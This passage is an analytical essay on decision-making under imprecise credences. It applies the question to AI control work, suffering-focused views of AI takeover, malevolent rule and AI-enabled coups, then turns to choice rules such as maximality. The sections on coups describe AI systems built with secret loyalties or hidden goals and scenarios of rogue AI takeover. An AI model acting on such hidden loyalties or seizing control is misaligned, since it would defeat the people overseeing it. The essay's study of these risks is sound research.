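The model assumes that the future will soon settle into one of four lasting states. In the first three, a civilisation from Earth settles space under the locked-in values of rogue AI, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans. The fourth covers everything else. The value of working on AI control is the sum, over the four states, of the change in each state's probability multiplied by that state's value:

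Δp(Rogue) × v(Rogue) + Δp(Benevolent) × v(Benevolent) + Δp(Malevolent) × v(Malevolent) + Δp(Other) × v(Other).

| State | Change in probability (Δp) | Value (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | fixed by the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The four changes must add up to zero, so the changes for the other three states determine the change for malevolent rule. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up, and claims only that there is no good reason to choose narrower ranges. Three pairs of examples show how the total can change sign within these ranges.

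| Δp Rogue | v Rogue | Δp Benevolent | v Benevolent | Δp Malevolent | v Malevolent | Δp Other | v Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.001 | −0.2 | 0.009 | 0 | +0.0058 |
| −0.02 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.001 | −0.2 | 0.009 | 0 | −0.0122 |
| −0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.005 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.005 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.5 | −0.0045 |
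| −0.002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.001 |
| −0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.0016 | −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In the top row, the probability of malevolent rule rises by 0.001, and the total is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

The next row changes only the value of the benevolent human future, from 2 to 0.2, which is below the 0.7 for rogue AI, so successful AI control does harm. In the middle pair, the work lowers the probability of rogue AI in one row and raises it in the other. In the bottom pair, it lowers that probability equally in both rows, but in the second row most of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to the "other" state, which is worse than rogue AI in this example.

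The model shows that the sign can change within these ranges, but not that the ranges are reasonable. One reader objected that DiGiovanni's stories about good projects backfiring need too many unlikely steps. If people have searched hard for better stories and failed to find any, that is some evidence that there are none. This is a fair reason to doubt that work on AI control could raise the risk of a takeover by a whole percentage point. But it doesn't affect the top pair, where the work succeeds as intended and the disagreement is over whether the human future is better. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that Shulman, Adelstein and Carlsmith defend mainstream work on existential risk against this sort of worry, but thinks they need to make the case much more carefully.

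### The same question with future good left out

A suffering-focused person can't use the model to decide what to do, because it gives each state a single net value that combines good and harm. A value of 0.7 could mean a little happiness and hardly any suffering, or enormous amounts of both. Such a person needs new figures for harm alone. The ones below are illustrative and are not DiGiovanni's.

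Suppose a project changes the probability of a takeover by between −0.02 and 0.005, and a takeover future could contain between 100 units less and 50 units more suffering than the future that would replace it. If there are no side effects, the extreme values of H are as follows, where a positive number means the project adds harm.

| | k = −100 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = −0.02 | 2 | −1 |
| δ = 0.005 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

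H ranges from −1 to 2, so the comparison is indeterminate even though it doesn't include future good. Neither factor determines the sign. Proving that the project works as intended would rule out the bottom row, but the top row contains both the greatest benefit and the greatest harm.

The number k also averages over the different futures that could replace a takeover. In the top row of DiGiovanni's examples, the probability of rogue AI falls by two percentage points. Half of that goes to benevolent humans, 45 percent to the "other" state and 5 percent to malevolent humans. Suppose these futures contain 60, 80 and 300 units of suffering, compared with 100 after a takeover. The average replacement contains 0.5 × 60 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.05 × 300 = 81 units, so k is 19 and preventing a takeover reduces suffering. If malevolent rule contained 700 units, the average would be 101 and k would be −1,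 so the sign of k can depend on a future that receives only 5 percent of the shifted probability.

### What could settle the signs

Evidence about δ is easier to get than evidence about k. Researchers can test whether control methods catch AI systems that misbehave in experiments, and they can watch whether companies with better safeguards go on to deploy riskier systems, which would suggest complacency. *The Learning Trap*, an essay on simulated agents with imprecise beliefs, shows why such feedback matters. One agent kept to the status quo whenever it couldn't compare its options. It never acted in 300 runs, so its ranges never narrowed. An agent with the same beliefs that simply picked an option did as well as one with precise probabilities. In one-off decisions without feedback, however, best guesses did no better than coin flips. AI safety work gets feedback about its intermediate steps,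 but a takeover would happen only once, and people could not observe the suffering that followed in time to learn from it.

The most useful evidence about k would probably concern digital minds. If they can't suffer, most of the harms of a takeover disappear, while humans could still spread wildlife through space, so k would probably be negative. If they can suffer but designing workers that don't takes no extra resources, even an indifferent AI might not need workers that suffer. If preventing their suffering takes substantial resources, much depends on whether those in charge are willing to devote those resources to it, which gives compassionate human control a clear advantage. It would also help to know how people will treat AI systems that might be conscious, and whether training on human data makes AI systems vengeful. Even with all this evidence, we still wouldn't know how AI systems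 bargain with each other or whether aliens would settle space in our place.

Someone might be confident that a takeover would be worse, and put k between 10 and 50. If δ is between −0.02 and 0.005, H then ranges from −1 to 0.25, so whether the project reduces harm depends on whether it could backfire. If they can also rule out backfiring, and put δ between −0.02 and −0.001, H ranges from −1 to −0.01. The project then reduces harm on every function, provided that its side effects add less than 0.01 units of harm.

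That is a demanding condition, because measures against one AI risk can make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of concentration of power. That risk is a reason to distribute AI widely and to be open about how governments and companies use it, but other risks are reasons to restrict access. The essay describes control of humanity by a small group of unelected people as a bad future even if everyone is well off, and says there is no simple way to resolve the conflict between distributing AI and restricting it.

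Someone who is confident that k is negative faces the same uncertainty about δ. They would have to accept that successful work against takeover increases expected suffering, but, as with human extinction, this wouldn't justify helping to cause one.

People who disagree about k could instead support work that makes takeover futures less bad without changing how likely they are. DiGiovanni describes research on making AI systems less prone to destructive conflict. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra aim that others would threaten in place of its real goals. If a takeover has a 10 percent probability and such work would reduce the suffering afterwards by 1 to 5 units, expected harm falls by 0.1 to 0.5 units, whatever the sign of k. But if the work also changed the probability of a takeover by up to 0.2 percentage points in either direction, and k ranged from −100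 to 50 as before, H would range from −0.7 to 0.1 and the comparison would again be indeterminate.

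## Judging the harms of permanent rule by malevolent actors

Permanent rule by a dictator who enjoys other people's suffering may be the easiest future to recognise as worse than the alternatives. Side effects aside, a measure against such rule changes expected suffering by δ × k, where δ is the measure's effect on the probability of such rule and k is the suffering expected under it minus the suffering expected without it. In the equivalent product for a misaligned AI takeover, both factors could be positive or negative. For malevolent rule, it seems fairly safe to assume that k is positive, so whether a measure reduces expected harm would depend on δ and the measure's side effects.

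### What counts as malevolence

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, start from what Hitler, Mao and Stalin seem to have had in common. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and watched the film of their deaths over and over. To describe such people, Althaus and Baumann use four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

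- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with no interest in morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits tend to occur together, and they come in degrees. Many people show mild forms of them, such as flattering their boss or enjoying a rival politician's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann call someone malevolent only if at least some of the traits are highly elevated.

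The most dangerous people may differ from the psychopaths researchers usually study, many of whom are in prison. A common checklist for psychopathy has one group of items for cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another for impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who score high on the first group and low on the second, because they can plan for years and hide what they are like.

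### Whether the regime would be worse than the alternative

Hitler, Mao and Stalin were responsible for several of the worst atrocities in history, which suggests that malevolent rulers cause more suffering than others. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. But some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used it fairly well, so personality probably matters too.

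The evidence about effects over centuries is much weaker. Without Stalin and Mao, China might not have become communist and might now have better relations with the United States. But the Second World War led to the founding of the United Nations, which may have made the world more stable. The long-term effects of a permanent regime would be somewhat easier to judge, because the regime would still be causing them directly, rather than through centuries of later events. With advanced technology, a sadistic ruler could create suffering on an unprecedented scale, and nobody would be left to restrain them.

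A person can be malevolent without being sadistic. A narcissistic ruler might want luxury and the admiration of billions of people, but have no interest in settling other star systems. Permanent rule by such a person would be a terrible loss to anyone who values freedom or a flourishing future. But for someone who counts only harms, it would be worse than a free civilisation that spreads through space and creates vast numbers of digital workers only if it contained more suffering.

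Suppose, for illustration, that the future without malevolent rule contains 100 units of suffering, a sadist's regime contains 700 and a non-sadist's contains 60. If q is the probability that a malevolent regime is sadistic, then

k = 700q + 60(1 − q) − 100 = 640q − 40.

So k is positive if more than one in sixteen such regimes would be sadistic. If q is between about 14 and 84 percent, k is between 50 and 500. At the low end, the average malevolent regime contains 150 units of suffering, so k would be negative if the alternative contained more than that. People who expect free societies to exploit digital minds on a huge scale might think it does, but it would take a great deal of accidental suffering to outweigh even a modest chance of a ruler who causes suffering deliberately. A range of 50 to 500 is therefore easier to defend than any all-positive range for an AI takeover.

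### How a ruler could become impossible to remove

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could end this dependence. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

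Three developments would make a coup easier. Institutional leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system that other people then trust and use. And a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or attacking computer networks. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways a coup could then happen. Plotters might turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances while staying in office.

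Coups have rarely led to permanent rule, because dictators die, their successors change course and their subjects rebel. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these limits. They thought a regime could preserve an exact digital record of its goals and leave AI systems to pursue them, and that such an institution could last for at least millions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how those in charge could write a constitution, build an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AI the power to do so. Althaus and Baumann add that a dictator might escape death by having their mind copied onto a computer.

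All of this requires AI that reliably does what the ruler wants. A plotter who hands an army to AI systems with hidden goals could cause an AI takeover. Permanent malevolent rule is therefore most likely if people have largely solved the technical problem of controlling AI, and solving that problem could make such rule more likely.

### What persistence is worth

The importance of preventing such a regime depends on how long preventing it would make a difference. Tarsney models this kind of question in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) by comparing spending $1 million on global health with spending it on trying to move the world into a better state that then persists. The main example is preventing human extinction, but the models also apply to efforts to improve institutions or values.

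The effect of the spending lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. For instance, a war might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved, or a new civilisation might arise where the old one had died out. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the probability that the effect survives for t years is e^(−rt). If humanity never leaves the solar system, the expected value of the spending is

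EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the change in the probability that the world is in the better state 1,000 years from now, and years are counted from that point. v is the yearly difference in value between the two states, and T is when the solar system can no longer support civilisation. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average number of years the effect lasts, so the expected value is about p × v ÷ r.

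One unit of value is the good that $1 million does when spent on global health, which Tarsney puts at 10,000 years of healthy life. With six billion people on Earth, v is 600,000 units a year. To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's work over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is deliberately low.

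If humanity settles space, v grows as people reach more stars:

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [v_E + v_S × n((t − t₀) × s)] × e^(−rt) dt.

In this version, v_E is the yearly value on Earth, v_S is the yearly value around each settled star, and n is the number of stars within a given distance of Earth. Settlement begins at date t₀ and spreads at speed s. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people.

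| Rate of cancelling events per year (r) | Average duration of the effect | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The spending beats global health when its value is above 1. If humanity settles space, r must be below about 0.000135, so the effect must last some 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012, so the effect must last more than 80 million years on average. Tarsney shows that even a small credence that humanity settles space and r is low can make the average favour the long-term project, though the result may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

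Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because people can more easily undo such reforms or achieve them later. A regime enforced by AI might be an exception. But preventing such a regime has a lasting benefit only if the free society is also durably protected from later takeovers. Suppose malevolent rule never ends once it begins, and a free society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to it each year. Preventing a takeover today would then delay malevolent rule by only about 1,000 years on average.

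A suffering-focused person can use the same formula by letting v stand for the suffering that the better state avoids each year. A lower r then makes k larger, but it doesn't determine whether p is positive. Tarsney notes that p can be negative, but adds that nobody would consider a project as a way to reach the better state unless they judged p to be positive. The models use precise probabilities, and Tarsney assumes that the main dispute isn't about harmful side effects.

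For someone with imprecise credences, p might range from −1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity settles space and r is 0.00001, the project's value then ranges from about −17,000 to 33,000. Lowering r to 0.000001 widens the range to between −24 million and 47 million. Greater persistence multiplies the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same factor.

### From an action to a lock-in

Some longtermists answer the problem of cluelessness by arguing that once the world enters a lasting state, what follows is highly predictable. Kollin and colleagues, who cite Tarsney for this idea, reply that even if the value of a lasting state is clear, the value of an action meant to bring it about or prevent it may not be. So many causal paths connect the action to the outcome that beliefs about the action's overall effect should be very imprecise.

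In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) distinguishes between causes that work in a wide range of circumstances and causes that work only in very particular ones. Flicking a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. Helping an old lady across the road may be one reason why a particular person is alive thirty years later, but only if countless other things also happen. Friederich thinks people can ignore such effects because nobody can foresee them.

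If AI is about to fix the values that will govern civilisation for millions of years, people today might have a dependable way to improve the far future, which medieval peasants lacked. But Friederich points out that one action can have several dependable effects that work against each other. Cutting nuclear stockpiles leaves fewer weapons to use, but it can tempt an enemy to strike first by weakening a country's ability to retaliate. Research on dangerous pathogens helps people prepare for pandemics, but it can also cause a laboratory leak or help someone build a weapon. Researchers can check a malaria charity's past work for harmful side effects, but they have no past cases to check for a lock-in that happens only once.

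Friederich's conclusion is weaker than that of Kollin and colleagues. Friederich says that people face much the same problem even if they tentatively expect one action to do more good than another, so long as the reasons are hard to weigh. Someone in that position could still find that every reasonable probability function favours the same action. The examples show that well-meant projects can backfire, and Friederich allows that there may be exceptions. One has to look at particular measures to see whether a comparison is indeterminate.

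### Screening leaders

Althaus and Baumann would like tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, for choosing political leaders, chief executives and anyone whose feedback trains powerful AI. People can easily lie in today's questionnaires and interviews. Former colleagues could describe a candidate more honestly, unless the candidate has charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might reveal pleasure at other people's pain, but researchers would have to develop them on known psychopaths, who may differ from people skilled enough to avoid detection. Officials already accept intrusive background checks to get top-secret clearance, so such tests might not seem outrageous for the most powerful jobs.

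Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and a test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would exclude 18 malevolent candidates and 49 others. Only 2 of the 933 who passed would be malevolent, so the proportion would fall from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. That is a large improvement, even though most of the exclusions would be mistaken.

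But the two who passed would probably be the best deceivers, and passing would make them seem trustworthy. A leader who controlled the test could do even more damage. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths, or use genetic selection against "antisocial tendencies" to breed out rebellion. Screening might therefore make malevolent rule less likely in a country with independent courts and more likely where a would-be dictator already holds office. The overall δ depends on which countries adopt the tests and which of those lead in AI.

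### Safeguards against power grabs

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI and to oversee the leading projects more closely. Audits can achieve their goal in fairly few steps. If auditors find that a military AI secretly obeys one executive, the army can refuse to use it, and that executive loses a way to seize power.

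Even with an audit, a dishonest auditor might use the deep access the work requires to insert a loyalty of their own, or an army might trust a system because the auditors missed its hidden loyalty. Using several independent teams would reduce both dangers. Closer government oversight is harder to judge because it shifts power from the leaders of AI companies to officials who answer to a head of state, and heads of state are also among the most likely plotters. Similarly, a rule that stops AI systems from helping anyone overthrow a government could protect a democracy, but also a dictator who had already taken over.

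Friederich notes that drawing attention to a neglected danger can alert malevolent people to it. For example, a detailed account of how AI could replace a disloyal army is useful to both legislators and plotters. As AI improves, however, ambitious generals and executives will probably notice the opportunity without help, while legislators may need a warning to act in time. Publicity would then do more to prevent coups than to inspire them, though this conclusion rests on a judgement about which group is likely to learn more from it.

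### Dispersing control of AI

Another way to prevent a coup is to make sure nobody has sole access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing advanced systems among several stakeholders and having governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Anyone who tried to seize power would then face opponents with comparable AI.

Sharing control of advanced AI also increases the chance that at least one controller is malevolent. Suppose that each possible controller has an independent 5 percent chance of being malevolent, and that a malevolent person in sole control would rule permanently. With one controller, the risk of permanent malevolent rule is 5 percent. With ten, the chance that at least one is malevolent is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Sharing therefore lowers the risk only if, when at least one of the ten is malevolent, the chance that a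 malevolent controller defeats all the others is below about one in eight. The chance seems likely to be that low if the ten are evenly matched and watch each other closely, and less likely to be if AI progress is so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

Rivals might also fight. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, so one such person among ten could make conflict much more dangerous. They also think political instability helps malevolent people rise to power. A war between rivals could therefore cause great suffering even if nobody won, and leave behind the conditions in which dictators usually emerge.

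The opposite strategy is to help a trusted company or country get so far ahead that no malevolent rival can catch up. Friederich warns that racing to beat less careful developers could produce powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. The strategy would also create the exclusive access that makes a coup possible, and the trusted leader's successor might not deserve the same trust.

### Working out the total

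Suppose that a measure changes the probability of permanent malevolent rule by between −0.01 and 0.002, and that k is between 50 and 500. A real project would have a far smaller effect, but scaling every δ down by the same factor wouldn't change any signs. Before side effects, the change in expected harm, H, is as follows.

| Change in probability (δ) | k = 50 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.5 | −5 |
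| −0.001 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 1 |

H runs from −5 to 1, so the comparison is indeterminate even though malevolent rule is worse than the alternative on every function. If we can rule out backfiring and put δ between −0.01 and −0.001, H runs from −5 to −0.05. The measure then determinately reduces harm, as long as its side effects add less than 0.05 units. Dispersing control of AI could fail this condition. If a war between rivals would add 40 units of harm, raising the chance of that war by 0.125 percentage points would cancel dispersal's smallest benefit of 0.05 units.

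Knowing more about the regime itself wouldn't settle the indeterminate case. If k were known to be exactly 200, H would still run from −2 to 0.4. Because k is positive throughout, H has the same sign as δ on every function, however k and δ are related.

Lock-in removes much of the imprecision about duration. A person who wants to prevent a permanent regime doesn't have to guess when it would fall or how its influence would fade afterwards. They need to predict their own effect on events only until the regime takes hold, perhaps a few decades from now. But those decades are still uncertain, since governments, companies and AI systems would compete for power in ways that have no close precedent. For an audit that checks one AI system for secret loyalties, it may be reasonable to exclude every function on which δ is positive. That exclusion is much harder to justify for a campaign to change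 which governments and companies control advanced AI.

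## Rules for choosing when the ranges overlap

People still have to decide whether to support a project when some of the probability functions they can't rule out give it a negative expected value, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so. Under some rules, people reduce each option's range of expected values to a single number and choose the option that scores best. Other rules only exclude certain options and let people choose any of the rest.

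### The donation case in numbers

Kollin and colleagues give a numerical example of choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish. Saving a child through the malaria charity does 10 units of good, and granting a child's wish through Make-A-Wish does 1. Future generations get −100 units if the world's resources run out and 50 units if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish. That probability, d, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 after a gift to the malaria charity, because the effects on population are uncertain.

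The wish charity's expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 on every function. The malaria charity's is

10 + d × (−100) + (1 − d) × 50 = 60 − 150d,

which falls from 15 at d = 0.3 to −60 at d = 0.8. The malaria charity is better if d is below 0.36, and the wish charity is better if d is above it. In the table, "min" and "max" stand for the lowest and highest values across the functions p in the credal set.

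| Rule | Formula | Wish charity | Malaria charity | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A is permissible unless some B has EVₚ(B) > EVₚ(A) for every p | permissible | permissible | either |
| E-admissibility | A is permissible if, for some p, EVₚ(A) ≥ EVₚ(B) for every B | best if d ≥ 0.36 | best if d ≤ 0.36 | either |
| Maximin (best worst case) | highest min EVₚ(A) | 6 | −60 | wish charity |
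| Maximax (best best case) | highest max EVₚ(A) | 6 | 15 | malaria charity |
| Hurwicz | highest α × min EVₚ(A) + (1 − α) × max EVₚ(A) | 6 | 15 − 75α | malaria charity if α < 0.12 |
| Midpoint | highest ½ × (min EVₚ(A) + max EVₚ(A)) | 6 | −22.5 | wish charity |
| Minimax regret | lowest max of (EVₚ(best option on p) − EVₚ(A)) | 9 | 66 | wish charity |

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the worst case a weight of α. An option's regret on a given function is how far it falls short of the best option on that function. The wish charity's regret is at most 15 − 6 = 9, and the malaria charity's is at most 6 − (−60) = 66.

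The number of rules that recommend the wish charity is no argument for it, because Kollin and colleagues chose the figures to show the structure of the problem. In their example, a gift to the malaria charity can greatly raise the risk of depletion but can't lower it. Rules that agree here disagree in other cases. For example, the measure against malevolent rule changed expected harm by between −5 and 1, so its value ranges from −1 to 5 compared with doing nothing. Maximin recommends against it because its worst value, −1, is less than 0. The midpoint rule recommends it because the midpoint is 2. Minimax regret also recommends it, because adopting it risks a regret of at most 1, while doing nothing risks a regret of up to 5.

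### Where each rule goes wrong

People who follow maximin act as if the lowest estimate for each option were correct. They would choose doing nothing over a project worth between −1 and 1,000. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it, and he cites a result by Bradley and Steele that people who follow maximin can end up paying to avoid free information. Maximin does solve Elga's puzzle about the two bets on rain. Someone who follows it and plans ahead will take the first bet, knowing that they will then take the second to turn a possible loss into a sure $5.

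Maximax is just as one-sided in the other direction. It would prefer a project worth between −1,000,000 and 16 to either charity.

The Hurwicz rule lets people weigh the two extremes against each other, but they have to choose the weight, α. A donor with an α of 0.11 gives to the malaria charity and one with an α of 0.13 gives to the wish charity, though nothing they know about the charities supports one figure over the other. The midpoint rule avoids this choice by setting α at one half, but the midpoint still depends on how one sets up the problem, as it did for the harm that required two steps.

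Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option minimax regret recommends. Suppose a third charity is worth 100 on the function where d is 0.3, and its value falls steadily to −1,000 where d is 0.8. The largest regret is now 94 for the wish charity, 85 for the malaria charity and 1,006 for the new charity. The rule therefore switches from the wish charity to the malaria charity, although neither of them has changed.

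E-admissibility, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, also depends on which options are available. Suppose the donor can also fund family planning, which is worth 0 where d is 0.3 and rises steadily to 60 where d is 0.8. Its value passes 6 at d = 0.35, before the malaria charity's value drops below 6 at d = 0.36. The wish charity is therefore never the best of the three, so E-admissibility forbids it. But the rule permits it when either rival is the only alternative, because neither rival is better on every function.

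Maximality still permits the wish charity in this case. Its main fault is that it permits so many options, including some that no function in the credal set ranks first.

### Mogensen's argument for maximal cluelessness

Mogensen nevertheless thinks maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require a preference between two options when the probability functions disagree about which is better. Every rule that scores options with a single number can require a donor to prefer one charity even though some of the donor's probability functions favour the other.

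If the evidence about the charities is as ambiguous as he thinks, at least one reasonable function ranks Make-A-Wish above the Against Malaria Foundation, and maximality then permits an impartial donor to give to either. He expects the same result for other leading health charities, since their effects on the risk of extinction are equally unclear. The same may be true of projects aimed directly at the far future, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims.

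E-admissibility might offer a way out when the donor has more than two options. A credence function that makes bednets look bad because they increase the population should make family planning look better than Make-A-Wish. If there is a more direct remedy for every worry about bednets, Make-A-Wish is not the best option on any credence function, and E-admissibility forbids it. Mogensen accepts the logic but doubts that well-tested remedies exist for all of these worries.

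Maximality also rules out some options. If a second wish charity were worth 7 on every function, the one worth 6 would be impermissible, while the malaria charity would stay permissible. So someone can be clueless about how bednets compare with wishes and still have to avoid the less efficient of two similar charities. This holds only if the similar charities have the same side effects, or nearly the same.

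Mogensen concludes that nobody has a compelling decision theory that takes the long term seriously, supports the usual rankings of charities and fully acknowledges how uncertain we are. He doesn't conclude that the rankings are false, and says he is inclined to believe them. But someone who says that a purely impartial donor must choose bednets has to reject the wide range of probabilities or defend a different rule.

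### Money pumps

Critics can attack maximality by showing that it permits a series of choices that is bound to end badly. Johan Gustafsson has used such money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked.

Suppose a donor plans to give to the malaria charity, and a friend has promised to add a bonus worth 1 unit. With the bonus, the gift is worth between −59 and 16. The donor then switches to the wish charity, which forfeits the bonus, and later switches back without regaining it. Maximality permits both switches. The donor ends up with a gift worth between −60 and 15, which is 1 unit worse on every function than the original plan.

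Maximality doesn't require either switch, so the donor can avoid the loss by not switching. But it seems wrong for a rule to permit both switches. DiGiovanni replies that the argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what people may choose at any point depends only on the options still open to them, not on what they have already given up. Elga relied on a similar idea when he argued that Sally may refuse the second bet whether or not she refused the first.

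A donor who rejects the principle can apply maximality to whole plans. Switching twice is determinately worse than never switching, so the donor may keep the original gift or switch once, but may not switch back. Another donor with the same beliefs, who had never been promised a bonus, may move from the wish charity to the malaria charity. It is odd for a theory that evaluates choices by their consequences to give the two donors different permissions when they face identical consequences. But remembering one's earlier choices is easy, and the alternative is to adopt a complete ranking that the evidence doesn't support.

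People can also lose out by being too cautious. A comment on *Why Not Subagents*, a LessWrong post about incomplete preferences, attributes certain money pumps to a short-sighted rule of rejecting any trade for something that at least one of the agent's utility functions ranks lower. A donor who started without the bonus and followed a similar rule would refuse to switch to the wish charity, even if they could then switch back to the malaria charity with the bonus added. People with incomplete preferences don't have to follow such a rule.

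### Taking the sugar

Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening concerns a single choice. His version uses prizes that nobody can rank, but the puzzle also works for the charities. A clerk tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the malaria gift and which gets the wish gift, then adds a bonus of 1 unit to the left envelope. The donor must pick an envelope without looking inside.

On every function the left envelope is worth exactly 1 unit more, so maximality requires the donor to take it. But the donor knows that looking inside would remove this preference, however the coin landed. The choice would be either between a malaria gift worth −59 to 16 and a wish gift worth 6, or between a wish gift worth 7 and a malaria gift worth −60 to 15, and both comparisons are indeterminate. It seems strange to insist on a preference that the donor knows would disappear with more information.

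Hare discusses a principle he calls Recognition, which would forbid preferring the sweetened envelope. Roughly, one gamble can't be better than another if, however things turn out, its prize isn't at least as good as the other's. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (*Share the Sugar*, 2024) think this principle is too strong because it conflicts with stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance favours a gamble that has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The sweetened envelope meets this condition, since each prize in it is a slightly better version of an equally likely prize in the other.

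But Tarsney and colleagues have an argument of their own against incomparable values, using a weaker principle called Negative Dominance. It allows one lottery to be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. Suppose that a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable, and that a small improvement to the artist's life wouldn't change this. A coin toss settles the lives of two people:

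| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first person an artist, second a banker | first person a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | both artists, with slightly improved lives | both bankers |

Lottery 2 is better for each person, since it offers the same chance of being a banker and an equal chance of a better life as an artist. It therefore seems better overall. But every outcome of Lottery 2 is incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance it isn't better overall. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to give up the claim that the banker's and artist's lives are incomparable.

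Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability should probably reject Negative Dominance, especially if they see incomparability as disagreement among several complete rankings. For example, suppose an artist's life is worth 10 and a banker's 0 on one ranking, the values are reversed on another, and the improvement adds 1. Lottery 1 is always worth 10. Lottery 2 is worth 22 or 0 on the first ranking and 2 or 20 on the second, so it averages 11 on both. On each ranking, a different outcome of Lottery 2 is better than Lottery 1. That seems a good enough reason to prefer Lottery 2.

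People who reject Negative Dominance can no longer say that they should always defer to the preferences they would have if they knew how things would turn out. This is a loss, because deferring to better-informed people is usually sensible. However, the argument concerns the values of outcomes, and a donor could rank all outcomes completely while having imprecise credences about which will occur. The envelopes show that a similar tension remains even then. DiGiovanni replies that principles of deference don't indicate which action has the better expected consequences. This is true, and a donor who gave up maximality because of the envelopes would still have no reason to favour bednets over wishes. But it is still odd to have a preference that one expects to lose.

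### Options that are best on no function

No one won the main prize in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2026 competition, but Aldred and Tremlett report that three essays won smaller prizes. Two of these essays are about choice rules. Elliott Thornley took first place with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which is about what happens when people can choose at random.

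Suppose a donor knows almost nothing about a claim X, so its probability, x, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how many lives each option saves.

| Option | If X is true | If X is false | Expected lives saved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 10 | 0 | 10x | 1 to 9 |
| Bet against X | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − x) | 1 to 9 |
| Sure thing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the bets | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 | 5 |

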